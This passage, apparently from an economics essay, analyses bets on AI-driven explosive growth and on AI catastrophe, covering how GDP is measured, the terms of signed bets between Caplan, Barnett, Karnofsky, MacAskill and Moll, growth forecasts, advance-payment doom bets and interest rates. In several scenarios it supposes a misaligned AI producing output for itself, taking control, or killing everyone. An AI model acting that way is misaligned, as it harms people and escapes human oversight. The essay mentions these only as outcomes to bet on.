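Much of the delay comes from averaging. Statisticians calculate growth for 2030 by comparing average output in 2030 with average output in 2029, and output in early 2030 is still close to its 2029 level. The official growth rate for 2030 is therefore 16%, even though output grows at an annual rate of 30% from the first day of the year. If the threshold is 30%, Anna has to wait two years for a figure that qualifies.

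This wait would only be a nuisance to Anna and Carla, but it matters much more if the takeoff lasts months. In the sequence Christiano described in 2021, the explosion comes about a year after AI takes over AI research. If AI took over that research in January 2030, the explosion would come before anyone published growth for 2030. Or if the 30% boom ended in catastrophe on August 31, the last figure, published at the end of July, would show output 12% above its level a year earlier, and Anna would die without having won a bet with a 15% threshold.

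She could ask for a faster test, such as one quarter of growth at an annual rate above 15%. Growth in the first quarter of 2030 would be about 16%, and she would win when BEA published it in late April, four months before the end. If that first estimate fell short of 15%, the figure published in July would still be about 30%. But annual rates exaggerate short-lived changes. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first Covid lockdowns, so the test would need a rule that excludes rebounds.

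### Choosing who or what decides

The parties can respond to these problems by using a measure other than a published series. Each alternative is closer to what they disagree about, but makes the result harder to predict or check.

| Measure | Better fit | Less certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Official output figures | None: they miss whatever statisticians miss | None, if the bet fixes the series and the edition |
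| Output as both parties see it | Counts anything both would recognize as growth | Either party can block a result |
| A named judge | Can rule on new cases, and before the data are out | The judge may be wrong, biased or unavailable |
| Energy use as well as output | Counts physical expansion that involves no payments | Nobody knows which threshold corresponds to a takeoff |
| A rule for output made by and for AI | Settles whether a machine economy counts | Somebody has to price goods that nobody buys |

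Christiano's offer to Yudkowsky relied on their shared view of the accounts, which leaves the bet unsettled if they disagree. A judge can settle it but will sometimes be wrong. Suppose Anna puts the chance of a boom at 60% and Ben at 10%, and the judge rules wrongly one time in ten, in either direction. Anna then puts her chance of winning at 58% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%), and Ben puts it at 18%. The gap between their estimates, which makes the bet possible, shrinks from 50 points to 40. An official series that misses one boom in five also shrinks it to 40, because it cuts their estimates to 48% and 8%. A judge is worth having only if the error rate is less than half the share of booms that the official figures would miss. That is plausible when AI is making things the statisticians can't price, but not when growth is 3% and everyone trusts the data.

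Energy use appeals to people who distrust GDP. Riedel suggested measuring it directly, and Trammell recommends it for tracking how fast civilization uses up the resources it can reach, though he doubts that any one index can serve every purpose. Factories that build more factories would need power even if their owners never sold anything. US grid operators publish electricity demand every hour, but world energy totals come out only once a year.

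But energy use would greatly understate a takeoff that came from better software. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, the cost of power for American AI doubled in 2025, while quality-adjusted AI production rose almost 24-fold. An energy condition would probably be met during the later, industrial part of a takeoff, when Anna has the least time left to collect.

How the parties combine energy with output also matters. If either one is enough, Anna gains a second way to win and should offer better odds in return. If the bet requires both, Ben and Carla are better protected against accounting tricks and bubbles, but Anna loses whenever growth comes mainly from software.

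The last remedy, for a case where machines work mostly for one another, is to count what they make for themselves. Astral Codex Ten suggests that GDP would probably work as a measure of takeoff if somebody could put a dollar value on whatever AI systems create for their own purposes. Suppose the human economy produces 100 and grows 3% a year, while AI systems produce 5, triple their output every year and use all of it to build more of themselves. If everything counts, total output grows by 12%, 28% and 62% over the next three years, and with a 15% threshold Anna wins in the second year. If only goods for people count, output grows by 3% each year and she never wins.

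Counting factories that build other factories is defensible, and so is excluding them. Carla might say that these factories have done nothing for anyone yet. Ben might want them excluded because they are part of the catastrophe he predicted, and Anna would reply that they are what she meant by a takeoff. A rule that counts them needs a price for the machines. The obvious choice is what people would pay to use them, but that price would collapse if the owners offered them all for sale. The cost of production is easier to check, but using it would understate growth as the machines got cheaper to build.

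Anna and Carla can use a fixed edition of the official US figures and a threshold of 10% or 15%, since both can wait for the data. They need a judge only as a backup in case BEA stops publishing or substantially changes its methods. Anna and Ben have more reason to let a judge rule early, using hourly electricity demand and company accounts. They should choose someone who follows AI closely and can answer within days, and agree beforehand that later revisions won't reverse a payment.

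## The growth bets people have signed

Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on terms, but between 2023 and August 2026, nine other people made four agreements to bet on whether growth will become explosive. Caplan and the economist Benjamin Moll both bet against it, and both hold versions of the ordinary-growth view. They expect to be alive to collect, so they could accept much simpler terms than Yudkowsky needed.

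| | Barnett against Sanders | Barnett against Caplan | Karnofsky against Caplan | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first side wins if | World output or energy use in some year is more than 30% above its earlier peak | World output in some year is more than 30% above its earlier peak | World output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | US output per person is at least 15% above its peak of a year or more earlier |
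| Deadline | January 1, 2043 | January 1, 2043 | End of 2044 | Last quarter of 2033 |
| Statistic | Real GWP; primary energy consumption | Real GWP | Real GWP as Caplan understands it, official or not | BEA's real GDP per person |
| Judge | None in the published summary | None | Caplan, with three backups | A neutral arbiter, if there is a dispute |
| Stakes | $1,000 against $4,000 | $500 against $2,000 | $1,000 against $5,000 | $60,000 against $240,000 |
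| Implied probability | 20% | 20% | 17% | 20% |

None of these agreements requires AI to be the cause. Christiano's offer to Yudkowsky did, because 10% growth could have other causes. The omission hardly matters for a boom, since nobody has proposed another likely cause of 30% world growth. It matters more for a collapse, because Karnofsky would win his bet if a nuclear war halved world output, even if AI played no part in the war.

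### Barnett's two bets

Caplan published the terms of both bets on his blog, Bet On It. Barnett made the first with Ted Sanders, who thought AI was very unlikely to greatly accelerate growth by 2043. Caplan then took nearly the same bet at half the stakes, without the condition on energy.

Sanders has to pay whenever Caplan does, and also if only energy use passes the threshold. They accepted the same odds, so Caplan got the better deal. The difference is probably small, because energy use can't rise 30% in a year unless somebody builds new supply equal to nearly a third of the world's existing total in that time, and that would usually show up in output too. The energy condition mainly protects Barnett if a boom doesn't appear in the output figures.

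Barnett argues that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, because factories can make computers much faster than people can raise children, and copying software costs very little. Those workers would also improve the technology. He expects physical limits to stop the acceleration eventually, but perhaps only at a growth rate far above today's.

Caplan replies that people overrate whatever they are thinking about, and that hundreds of bottlenecks hold back even excellent technology, the worst of which he thinks are political. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits, and he doesn't believe any AI could talk regulators out of requiring them.

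His example is more extreme than the bet requires. He loses if world output rises by a little over 30%, which could happen even if most countries had no boom. If countries that produce a third of world output doubled theirs in a year and the rest grew by 3%, world output would rise by 35%. One of his readers made the related point that countries which resist AI could be outcompeted. Still, a doubling in the United States alone would probably not be enough for him to lose.

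### Karnofsky's bet on a boom or a collapse

Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad, so his bet with Caplan pays him in either case. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in human history.

For output to quadruple by 2044, it has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year (1.072^20 is about 4), and it has already fallen behind that pace. Based on the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026, growth has to average about 7.6% over the remaining 18 years. If growth stays at 3% for longer, later growth has to be much faster.

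| World growth after the acceleration | Latest year it can begin, after 3% growth since 2024 |
|---|---|
| 8% a year | 2028 |
| 10% a year | 2032 |
| 15% a year | 2037 |
| 20% a year | 2039 |
| 30% a year | 2041 |

If 10% growth began in 2033, output in 2044 would be 3.98 times its 2024 level, and Karnofsky would lose the bet.

Caplan judges the bet himself, although he has $5,000 at stake. Two terms favor Karnofsky. Caplan has to pay if it is merely plausible that output reached the target, and he has promised to count production that official figures leave out. Karnofsky's example is a misaligned AI that makes huge amounts of stuff for its own purposes without attacking anyone. Caplan would count that output even if no human bought or used it. The other three agreements either leave open whether such output counts or rely on official figures that would probably exclude it.

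This arrangement depends on trust and on Caplan caring more about his reputation than about $5,000. He also chose the backup judges, starting with the economist Alex Tabarrok.

### The rules of the August 2026 bet

The newest agreement, made up of three separate bets, has the largest stakes and the most detailed rules. The philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, Ho is risking $200,000 to win $50,000.

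They settled the terms publicly on X within about two days, according to the summary in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Moll posted the rule about earlier peaks, which protects him from paying for a rebound. MacAskill posted the rule that only humans count as people, which protects him from a change in how the statistics count people.

Suppose output per person reaches a record $70,000 in the first quarter of 2030. Under the peak rule, MacAskill's side wins if the figure for the first quarter of 2031 is $80,500 or more. The rule leaves out the three quarters in between because output per person would otherwise have to jump by 15% in three months. With those quarters left out, steady growth of about 3.6% a quarter is enough to win.

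The humans-only rule matters if official statistics someday count AI systems as part of the population. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output one year, and the next year the same people and 50 AI systems produce 130. Output per human has risen by 30%, but output per person has fallen by 13% if the AI systems are counted as people. Without the rule, MacAskill could lose the bet because there were so many AI workers, which is what he would expect in a boom.

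If a bet measures output per person, total output has to grow slightly faster when the population is growing. If the population grows by 0.5% in a year, total output has to grow by 15.6% for output per person to grow by 15%. A shrinking population makes the threshold easier to reach. If a disaster killed one American in seven and machines kept total output unchanged, output per person would rise by 16.7%, and the people who bet on explosive growth would win.

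Because the bet settles immediately, MacAskill's side can collect in 2030 for a boom in 2030. Any BEA release can trigger settlement, so they also have several chances to win on the same quarter. If BEA first reports growth of 14.2% and revises it to 15.6% a year later, they win when the revision is published. No later revision can reverse a win.

The close-call rule limits this advantage. BEA's third estimate settles any result between 14.5% and 15.5%, so if growth were revised to 15.2% much later, the bet would depend on the older estimate, which might be too low.

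The weakest part of the agreement is that the parties haven't yet chosen an arbiter. If BEA drops the series or the parties disagree about the result, a neutral person decides, and they may find it harder to agree on someone once $300,000 depends on the ruling.

Other people have joined the bet since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays the economist Arnold Kling's description, which places the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Both amounts are double his original stakes, which would be consistent with Patel having matched MacAskill's $10,000.

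Hanson's choice shows that the side someone takes in a bet reveals little about their wider view. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected AI to transform the economy over decades. Someone who still thought so could consistently bet against a boom by 2033.

### If growth stays normal and everyone then dies

Who wins these bets varies a good deal between scenarios that all sound like a takeoff. In the table below, economic growth is 3% a year except where stated, the United States grows as fast as the world, and energy use grows no faster than output.

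| What happens | Barnett's two bets | Karnofsky against Caplan | August 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 3% | Barnett loses | Karnofsky loses | MacAskill's side loses |
| Growth is 12% a year from 2030 | Barnett loses | Karnofsky wins in 2040 | MacAskill's side loses |
| Growth is 20% in 2031 alone | Barnett loses | Karnofsky loses | MacAskill's side wins |
| Growth is 40% in 2038 alone | Barnett wins | Karnofsky loses | MacAskill's side loses |
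| AI kills everyone late in 2030 | Barnett loses on paper | Karnofsky wins on paper | MacAskill's side loses on paper |

The second row is the most surprising because Barnett and MacAskill would both lose money if growth ran at 12% for 15 years, even though that would be the greatest boom in history.

The last row describes the world that Ben, who holds the abrupt view, considers most likely. Under three of the four agreements, the people who expected nothing unusual would win in that world. Sanders, Moll and Ho would win on paper, as would Caplan in his bet with Barnett, though that bet lapses if either man dies. The terms don't distinguish someone who foresaw the catastrophe from someone who dismissed the possibility.

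Only Karnofsky's terms mention a collapse. If everyone died late in 2030, output for that year would still be close to normal, so he would not meet the condition until 2031. By then both parties and Caplan's three backup judges would be dead, and the stakes are void anyway if either man dies.

He might not even win under the bet's terms. Caplan promised to count unusual production, so output might never fall by half if AI systems kept the factories running for themselves. The target also gets harder to reach as the economy grows, because it is fixed at half the 2024 level. With 3% annual growth, output would have to fall by 58% in 2030 or by 72% in 2044.

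The collapse clause has value only in disasters that both men survive, so it helps someone who fears a war or a long depression but does little for Ben.

### Similar odds on very different events

The implied probabilities are all between 17% and 20%, although the events are far from equally likely. Yearly chances are a better comparison because the bets run for different lengths of time. If the chance is the same every year, a 20% chance over the August bet's seven and a third years is about 3% a year. The yearly chance is 1.1% for Barnett's bets, which run for nearly 20 years, and 0.9% for Karnofsky's. The August bet has an easier threshold, but its backers need a much higher yearly chance to break even.

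People probably settle on odds of four or five to one because they are convenient and attractive to both sides. You can't tell from the odds whether Caplan's estimate is 15% or 0.1%.

Forecasts of the chance that Barnett's condition will be met fall on both sides of 20%. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave Caplan an 84.4% chance of winning, which would be worth $110 to him on average. In mid-2025, the play-money market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put the chance of a year with that much growth before 2043 at 45%, which would be worth $625 to Barnett on average. Few people had traded in that market, and a trader who thought the price was wrong would have had to tie up play money for 17 years to profit fully from it. The Metaculus figure is probably the better guide, though it also comes from few people.

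### Published forecasts

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points or lower, and the other two are 18 and 30. Because of this gap, it would make little difference to these forecasters whether a bet used a threshold of 10% or 15%.

The low estimates mostly come from multiplying the share of work that AI can do by the savings on that work. Acemoglu starts with 20% of US tasks exposed to AI and assumes that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labor cost. Since labor is only part of total cost, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

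The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek use the same kind of arithmetic and get a result 25 times as large. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. They also add a percentage point to annual growth because those workers speed up innovation.

The two high estimates come from models in which AI takes over nearly all human work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18% growth by assuming that AI can do all human work within 20 years. The 30% figure comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Both figures describe what would follow if automation went fast enough, so a bettor couldn't copy either one as a plain prediction.

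### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Moll explained his side of the bet a few weeks after making it, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). He and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline and stress that this would already be massive.

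They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They suspect most people would name lower growth rates if they did this.

This is good advice, but it counts for less against a bet on a single year. If growth were 2% for 14 years and 15% for one, people would be only 52% richer at the end, and MacAskill could still win. Intuitions about levels can also be wrong. Several East Asian economies grew at around 10% a year for long periods, which must have been hard to imagine beforehand.

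Moll and Imas accept that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. In the textbook model, extra machines add less and less to output because there aren't enough workers to use them. If machines replace the workers, that limit disappears and machines can keep producing more machines.

A simple version of such an economy shows how much then depends on the details. Let each $1 of machines produce A dollars of output a year, of which owners reinvest a share s, while a share d of the machines wears out. Growth is then:

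s × A − d

Full automation can lead to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap and productive enough. If each year $1 of machines produces 33 cents of output, owners reinvest a quarter of that output and 5% of the machines wear out, growth is 0.25 × 33% − 5%, or about 3%. If $1 of machines produces $1 of output instead, growth is 20%.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

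- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, and don't shift to goods that need human contact, messy human jobs or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

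Suppose a bettor gives each of the five assumptions the same chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. Each needs a chance of about 72% for all five to have a 20% chance of holding, because 0.72^5 is roughly 0.2. At 90% each, the chance that all five hold is 59%, and at 60% each it is 8%. So a bettor can think every assumption is more likely than not to hold and still be right to side with Moll.

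But a long list of assumptions can make an event look less likely than it is. If one of these assumptions holds, the others tend to be more likely, since AI that can automate research would probably automate much other work as well. Some may not be necessary for a single year of 15% growth, because a huge investment boom could perhaps produce one before AI had taken over research. The fourth assumption also doesn't have to hold completely, because cyberattacks would have to destroy a great deal to turn a boom into ordinary growth.

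I would not treat the bet as a test of the whole essay either. If US growth rose to 12% in 2032, Moll would still win the bet, even though he and Imas would have been badly wrong about double-digit growth.

### The survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 that asked for numerical estimates. They recruited 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy groups, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average to complete. Only around 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, so they weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

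Participants considered three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

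The next table shows the median forecasts for US growth if the rapid scenario comes true. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Range for 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

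Even the AI experts' upper figure is below 10%, but the survey's figures are five-year averages, and the August bet requires only one exceptional year. Growth of 2.5% a year for four years and 15% in the fifth averages 4.9%, which is within the economists' range for 2025–2029. The survey suggests such a year is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The scenario probabilities can be compared more directly with the odds. Suppose a year of 15% growth is certain in the rapid scenario and impossible in the other two. An economist who gives the rapid scenario a 14% probability should still take Moll's side of the bet at odds that imply a 20% probability. However, the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the bet runs until 2033, so rapid progress could arrive in between. A quarter of the economists also gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more.

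The forecasts may be too cautious. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently, and they acknowledge that people may have stuck too closely to it. They paid participants by the hour, with prizes for well-written explanations, so nobody earned more by being accurate. The survey also ended before most of the AI advances of 2026. A separate panel that February gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

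That last result fits the survey's main finding about why people disagree. Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. Cunningham, by contrast, had concluded that the dispute was mostly about how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have understood "rapid" differently, and that few of them held the most extreme views found in the AI industry.

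Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers another explanation, that the two camps start from different beliefs about how the world changes. If so, new AI systems will do little to bring them together, and they will have to wait for growth figures. Moll's case supports Karger and colleagues, since he agrees with the technologists about AI but bets against them on economic grounds.

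### What people at AI companies predict

Predictions from the AI industry are much higher, but many would not be enough to win these bets even if they came true. Moll and Imas quote several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has said AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

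Somebody who agrees with Amodei should mostly side with Moll, because nearly all of Amodei's 10% to 15% range is below the threshold. Amodei's forecast would suit Karnofsky's bet much better at 10% a year, if the whole world grew that fast by 2032. Aschenbrenner's 30% would easily win the August bet if it came by 2033, but it is right on the boundary of Barnett's. Douglas's doublings would win all four bets if they came early, but a first doubling in 2036 would be too late for MacAskill.

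The extreme scenario in Anthropic's economic model, with growth of 15% a year, is very close to the August threshold. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* puts US output in 2030, in 2025 prices, at $44.4 trillion in that scenario and $34.1 trillion if AI matters only about as much as the internet did. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, mentioned the higher figure at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 and admitted that it sounded far-fetched. The company doesn't present the figure as a prediction.

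If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person in the extreme scenario would rise by 14.4%, just too little to win MacAskill's bet or even to trigger its close-call rule. His side would need growth to speed up a little more before the end of 2033.

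## Paying in advance, and what money is worth near the end

If Ben's sudden catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to pay him, even if he picked the right side of a growth bet. An advance-payment bet gets around this by having the person who doubts the catastrophe pay at the start. The person who expects it pays back a larger sum if the world survives. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this "uninsurance", because the seller collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine.

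### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI ends the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky never repays it. Otherwise he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for US consumer prices. If prices rise by 40% over the 13 years, he will owe $280.

A loan of $100 for 13 years at 5.5% real interest would work the same way, since 1.055^13 is about 2. Caplan himself said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

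Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky insisted on specifying the surface, so survivors in mine shafts would not count against him. But if AI took control and left people alive, he would still owe the $200. Christiano's definition of a takeover includes that case, so someone who shares Christiano's worries should think a takeover is more likely than a win for Yudkowsky's side of the bet.

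The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2017, and he warned readers that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong opinion. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on AlphaGo and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he wanted Caplan's luck to help the world survive.

### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has taken Yudkowsky's side twice on much more expensive terms. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who thought the yearly risk of human extinction was about one in ten million, sent €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Grilo planned to name The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

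In the second bet, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The other terms match those of his first bet, with Yudkowsky, but Caplan considered this one a much better deal because he would double his money in under four years.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment, before inflation | Due | Real interest per year |
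|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | 19% or more |

In December 2026, all three repayments are still to come. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000, but in nearly a year only one person before Grilo had accepted, for about $30.

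### Terms that suit both sides

Suppose the optimist pays $1 now and the pessimist repays R inflation-adjusted dollars in T years if the world survives. Either of them could invest a dollar today at the real interest rate r, so it counts for (1+r)^T dollars in T years.

The pessimist puts the chance of doom at p and so expects to repay (1−p)R on average. The bet is worth taking if:

(1−p)R < (1+r)^T

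The optimist puts the chance of doom at q and gains if:

(1−q)R > (1+r)^T

Both conditions hold when R lies between (1+r)^T/(1−q) and (1+r)^T/(1−p), so there is a range of acceptable terms whenever the pessimist thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the optimist does.

Ben and Carla's bet runs for 13 years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2039, and r is 3%, about what US inflation-linked bonds now pay. At that rate, a dollar at the start is worth $1.47 at the end. Carla puts the chance of doom at 1%, so she accepts any R above $1.48. Ben puts it at 70%, so he accepts any R below $4.90. If they settle on $3, then for each dollar Carla pays up front, she expects to get back $2.97 and Ben expects to repay 90 cents.

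The same formula gives the chance of doom at which each bet already made breaks even, which is 1 − (1+r)^T/R.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bet with Grilo (3 years and 8 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Pays at any chance of doom | 29% |

Colbourn thought he had a roughly 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo. By that estimate, the bet was slightly profitable for him at a 3% interest rate. Yudkowsky's break-even point depends so heavily on the interest rate that he may have accepted because he feared doom, or merely because he thought 5.5% was a fair rate for a loan.

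### Why not take out a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either.

The option to borrow elsewhere undermines the formula. Suppose a bank will lend Ben $100 at 6% real interest. After 13 years he owes $213, but only if the world survives, which he gives a 30% chance, so he expects to repay 0.3 × $213, or $64. Under the bet with Carla he owes $300 and expects to repay $90. The bank's offer is better whatever Ben thinks about doom, because he discounts both debts by the same chance of survival. He should take Carla's money only if she asks for less than $213.

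The optimist's probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the repayment she should accept either. Carla could put her $100 into government bonds at 3% and have $147 in 2039 if the world survives. A catastrophe would wipe out the bonds as well as the repayment, so she should accept any repayment above $147. The repayments that suit both now range from $147 to $213. These limits depend on the rates at which Carla can lend and Ben can borrow, not on anyone's beliefs about AI, so two people who both thought doom was impossible could agree on $180.

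Hanson had raised the same problem with an older proposal by Yudkowsky. Someone who expected a late apocalypse would pay someone who expected an early one an ounce of gold a year until the predicted date, then receive two ounces a year if nothing had happened. Hanson replied that the prices would just reproduce interest rates, which combine people's wish to have things sooner with their doubts about being paid. Yudkowsky agreed.

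One answer from defenders of these bets is that some pessimists can't get the loan. Banks had refused Colbourn a mortgage because he had no stable income, regardless of his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise and a crash could force him to sell. At a steady 10%, he would have had to repay about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan for the length of Grilo's bet, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet.

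Colbourn also hoped the publicity from a bet for a large sum would persuade other people to take the risk seriously, and he thought $10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. These are good reasons to pay more than a bank would charge for a loan, but they make the terms harder to interpret, because part of the premium was for publicity.

Another suggestion was to subtract the cost of an ordinary loan from the repayment and treat only the rest as the stake. If Yudkowsky had promised $400 instead of $200, the extra $200 would have shown how confident he was. But a pessimist with access to credit would never agree to pay the extra, and the suggestion's proposer later dropped it for that reason.

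Grilo's better reply was that a pessimist should borrow from the cheapest lender first, keep borrowing until the next loan costs as much as the bet, and then take both. The original formula applies again to somebody who has run out of cheaper credit. If Ben were in that position, accepting $300 at r = 3% would suggest that he puts the chance of doom above 51%, since otherwise the bet isn't worth it to him. But to infer this, an observer would need to know about his other debts and how impatient he was for money.

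Caplan uses the objection against the pessimists. He has never met anyone worried about AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Their not borrowing is some evidence that they doubt it, though people have other reasons to avoid debt. Ben still gives the world a 30% chance of surviving, and if it does, bankruptcy would hurt him more than a few luxuries would please him now. Many pessimists would also rather work on making survival more likely, and a ruined reputation would make that harder.

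### Interest rates as evidence

If enough people expected doom and borrowed accordingly, interest rates would rise. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that rates should therefore carry information about what investors expect from AI. Their starting point is a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is how much people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying before it arrives. g is expected growth, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a lean period followed by a rich one. People have little or no reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years or to be very rich, so lenders become scarce and rates go up. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, if people went from expecting 2% growth to being certain of 30%, the real rate would rise from 3% to 31%.

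They then put probabilities into a fuller model. They assumed a 2% to 4% chance each year that transformative AI would arrive, a 15% chance that it would kill everyone if it did, and growth of 30% a year if it arrived and people survived. The 30-year real rate in the model was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI never arrived. With a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than without it. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so either investors didn't expect anything like this or they were badly wrong.

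Raising the chance that the AI is lethal from zero to 100% raises the model's interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So we can't use high real rates to tell whether Anna's boom or Ben's catastrophe is more likely. But Anna and Ben could both bet against Carla that rates will rise, whereas in a bet on growth Ben would be on Carla's side.

Chow and colleagues suggested betting against long-term government bonds. A fund whose bonds have a duration of 20 years loses about 20% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Christiano has written publicly that he bet against 30-year bonds. The trade pays before a catastrophe if other investors come to fear one too, but not if the catastrophe arrives suddenly while markets are still calm.

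Rates have risen a lot since then. On November 23, 2026, inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 30-year rate has about doubled in four years but is still far below what the model predicts for someone with a five-year timeline, even though the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts give timelines that short or shorter.

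AI may be pushing rates up simply because companies are borrowing and spending so much on it. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that big technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Morningstar's *What’s Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes most of this year's increase to the strength of the US economy, including AI spending. Two-year yields had risen by 1.17 percentage points and 30-year yields by just 0.49. If investors had started expecting a transformed world in the 2030s, 30-year yields should have risen at least as much as two-year yields.

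Some evidence also fits the theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, investors took good news about AI progress as a sign of slower growth in consumption, or of a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But yields could also have fallen because investors expected AI profits to go to wealthy households that save most of what they earn, or to make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right.

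Growth may not lower the value of future money the way the formula assumes. Decker (2025) points out in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that better goods can make a future dollar worth more than a present one. If $1,000 will someday buy a treatment that isn't available at any price today, people should save for it, which would lower interest rates.

These disputes make bond yields a poor measure of how likely anyone thinks doom is. A reason to watch them anyway is that bond traders risk billions of dollars on being right, far more than the few hundred that Caplan and Colbourn are risking.

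### Default and escrow

Under Caplan's 2017 post, a commenter named Ted Sanders listed three things the bet depended on: that both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle, that real rates would stay low, and that the world would survive. He thought the first mattered most. If the optimist expects the pessimist to default with probability d, the optimist gains only if:

(1−q)(1−d)R > (1+r)^T

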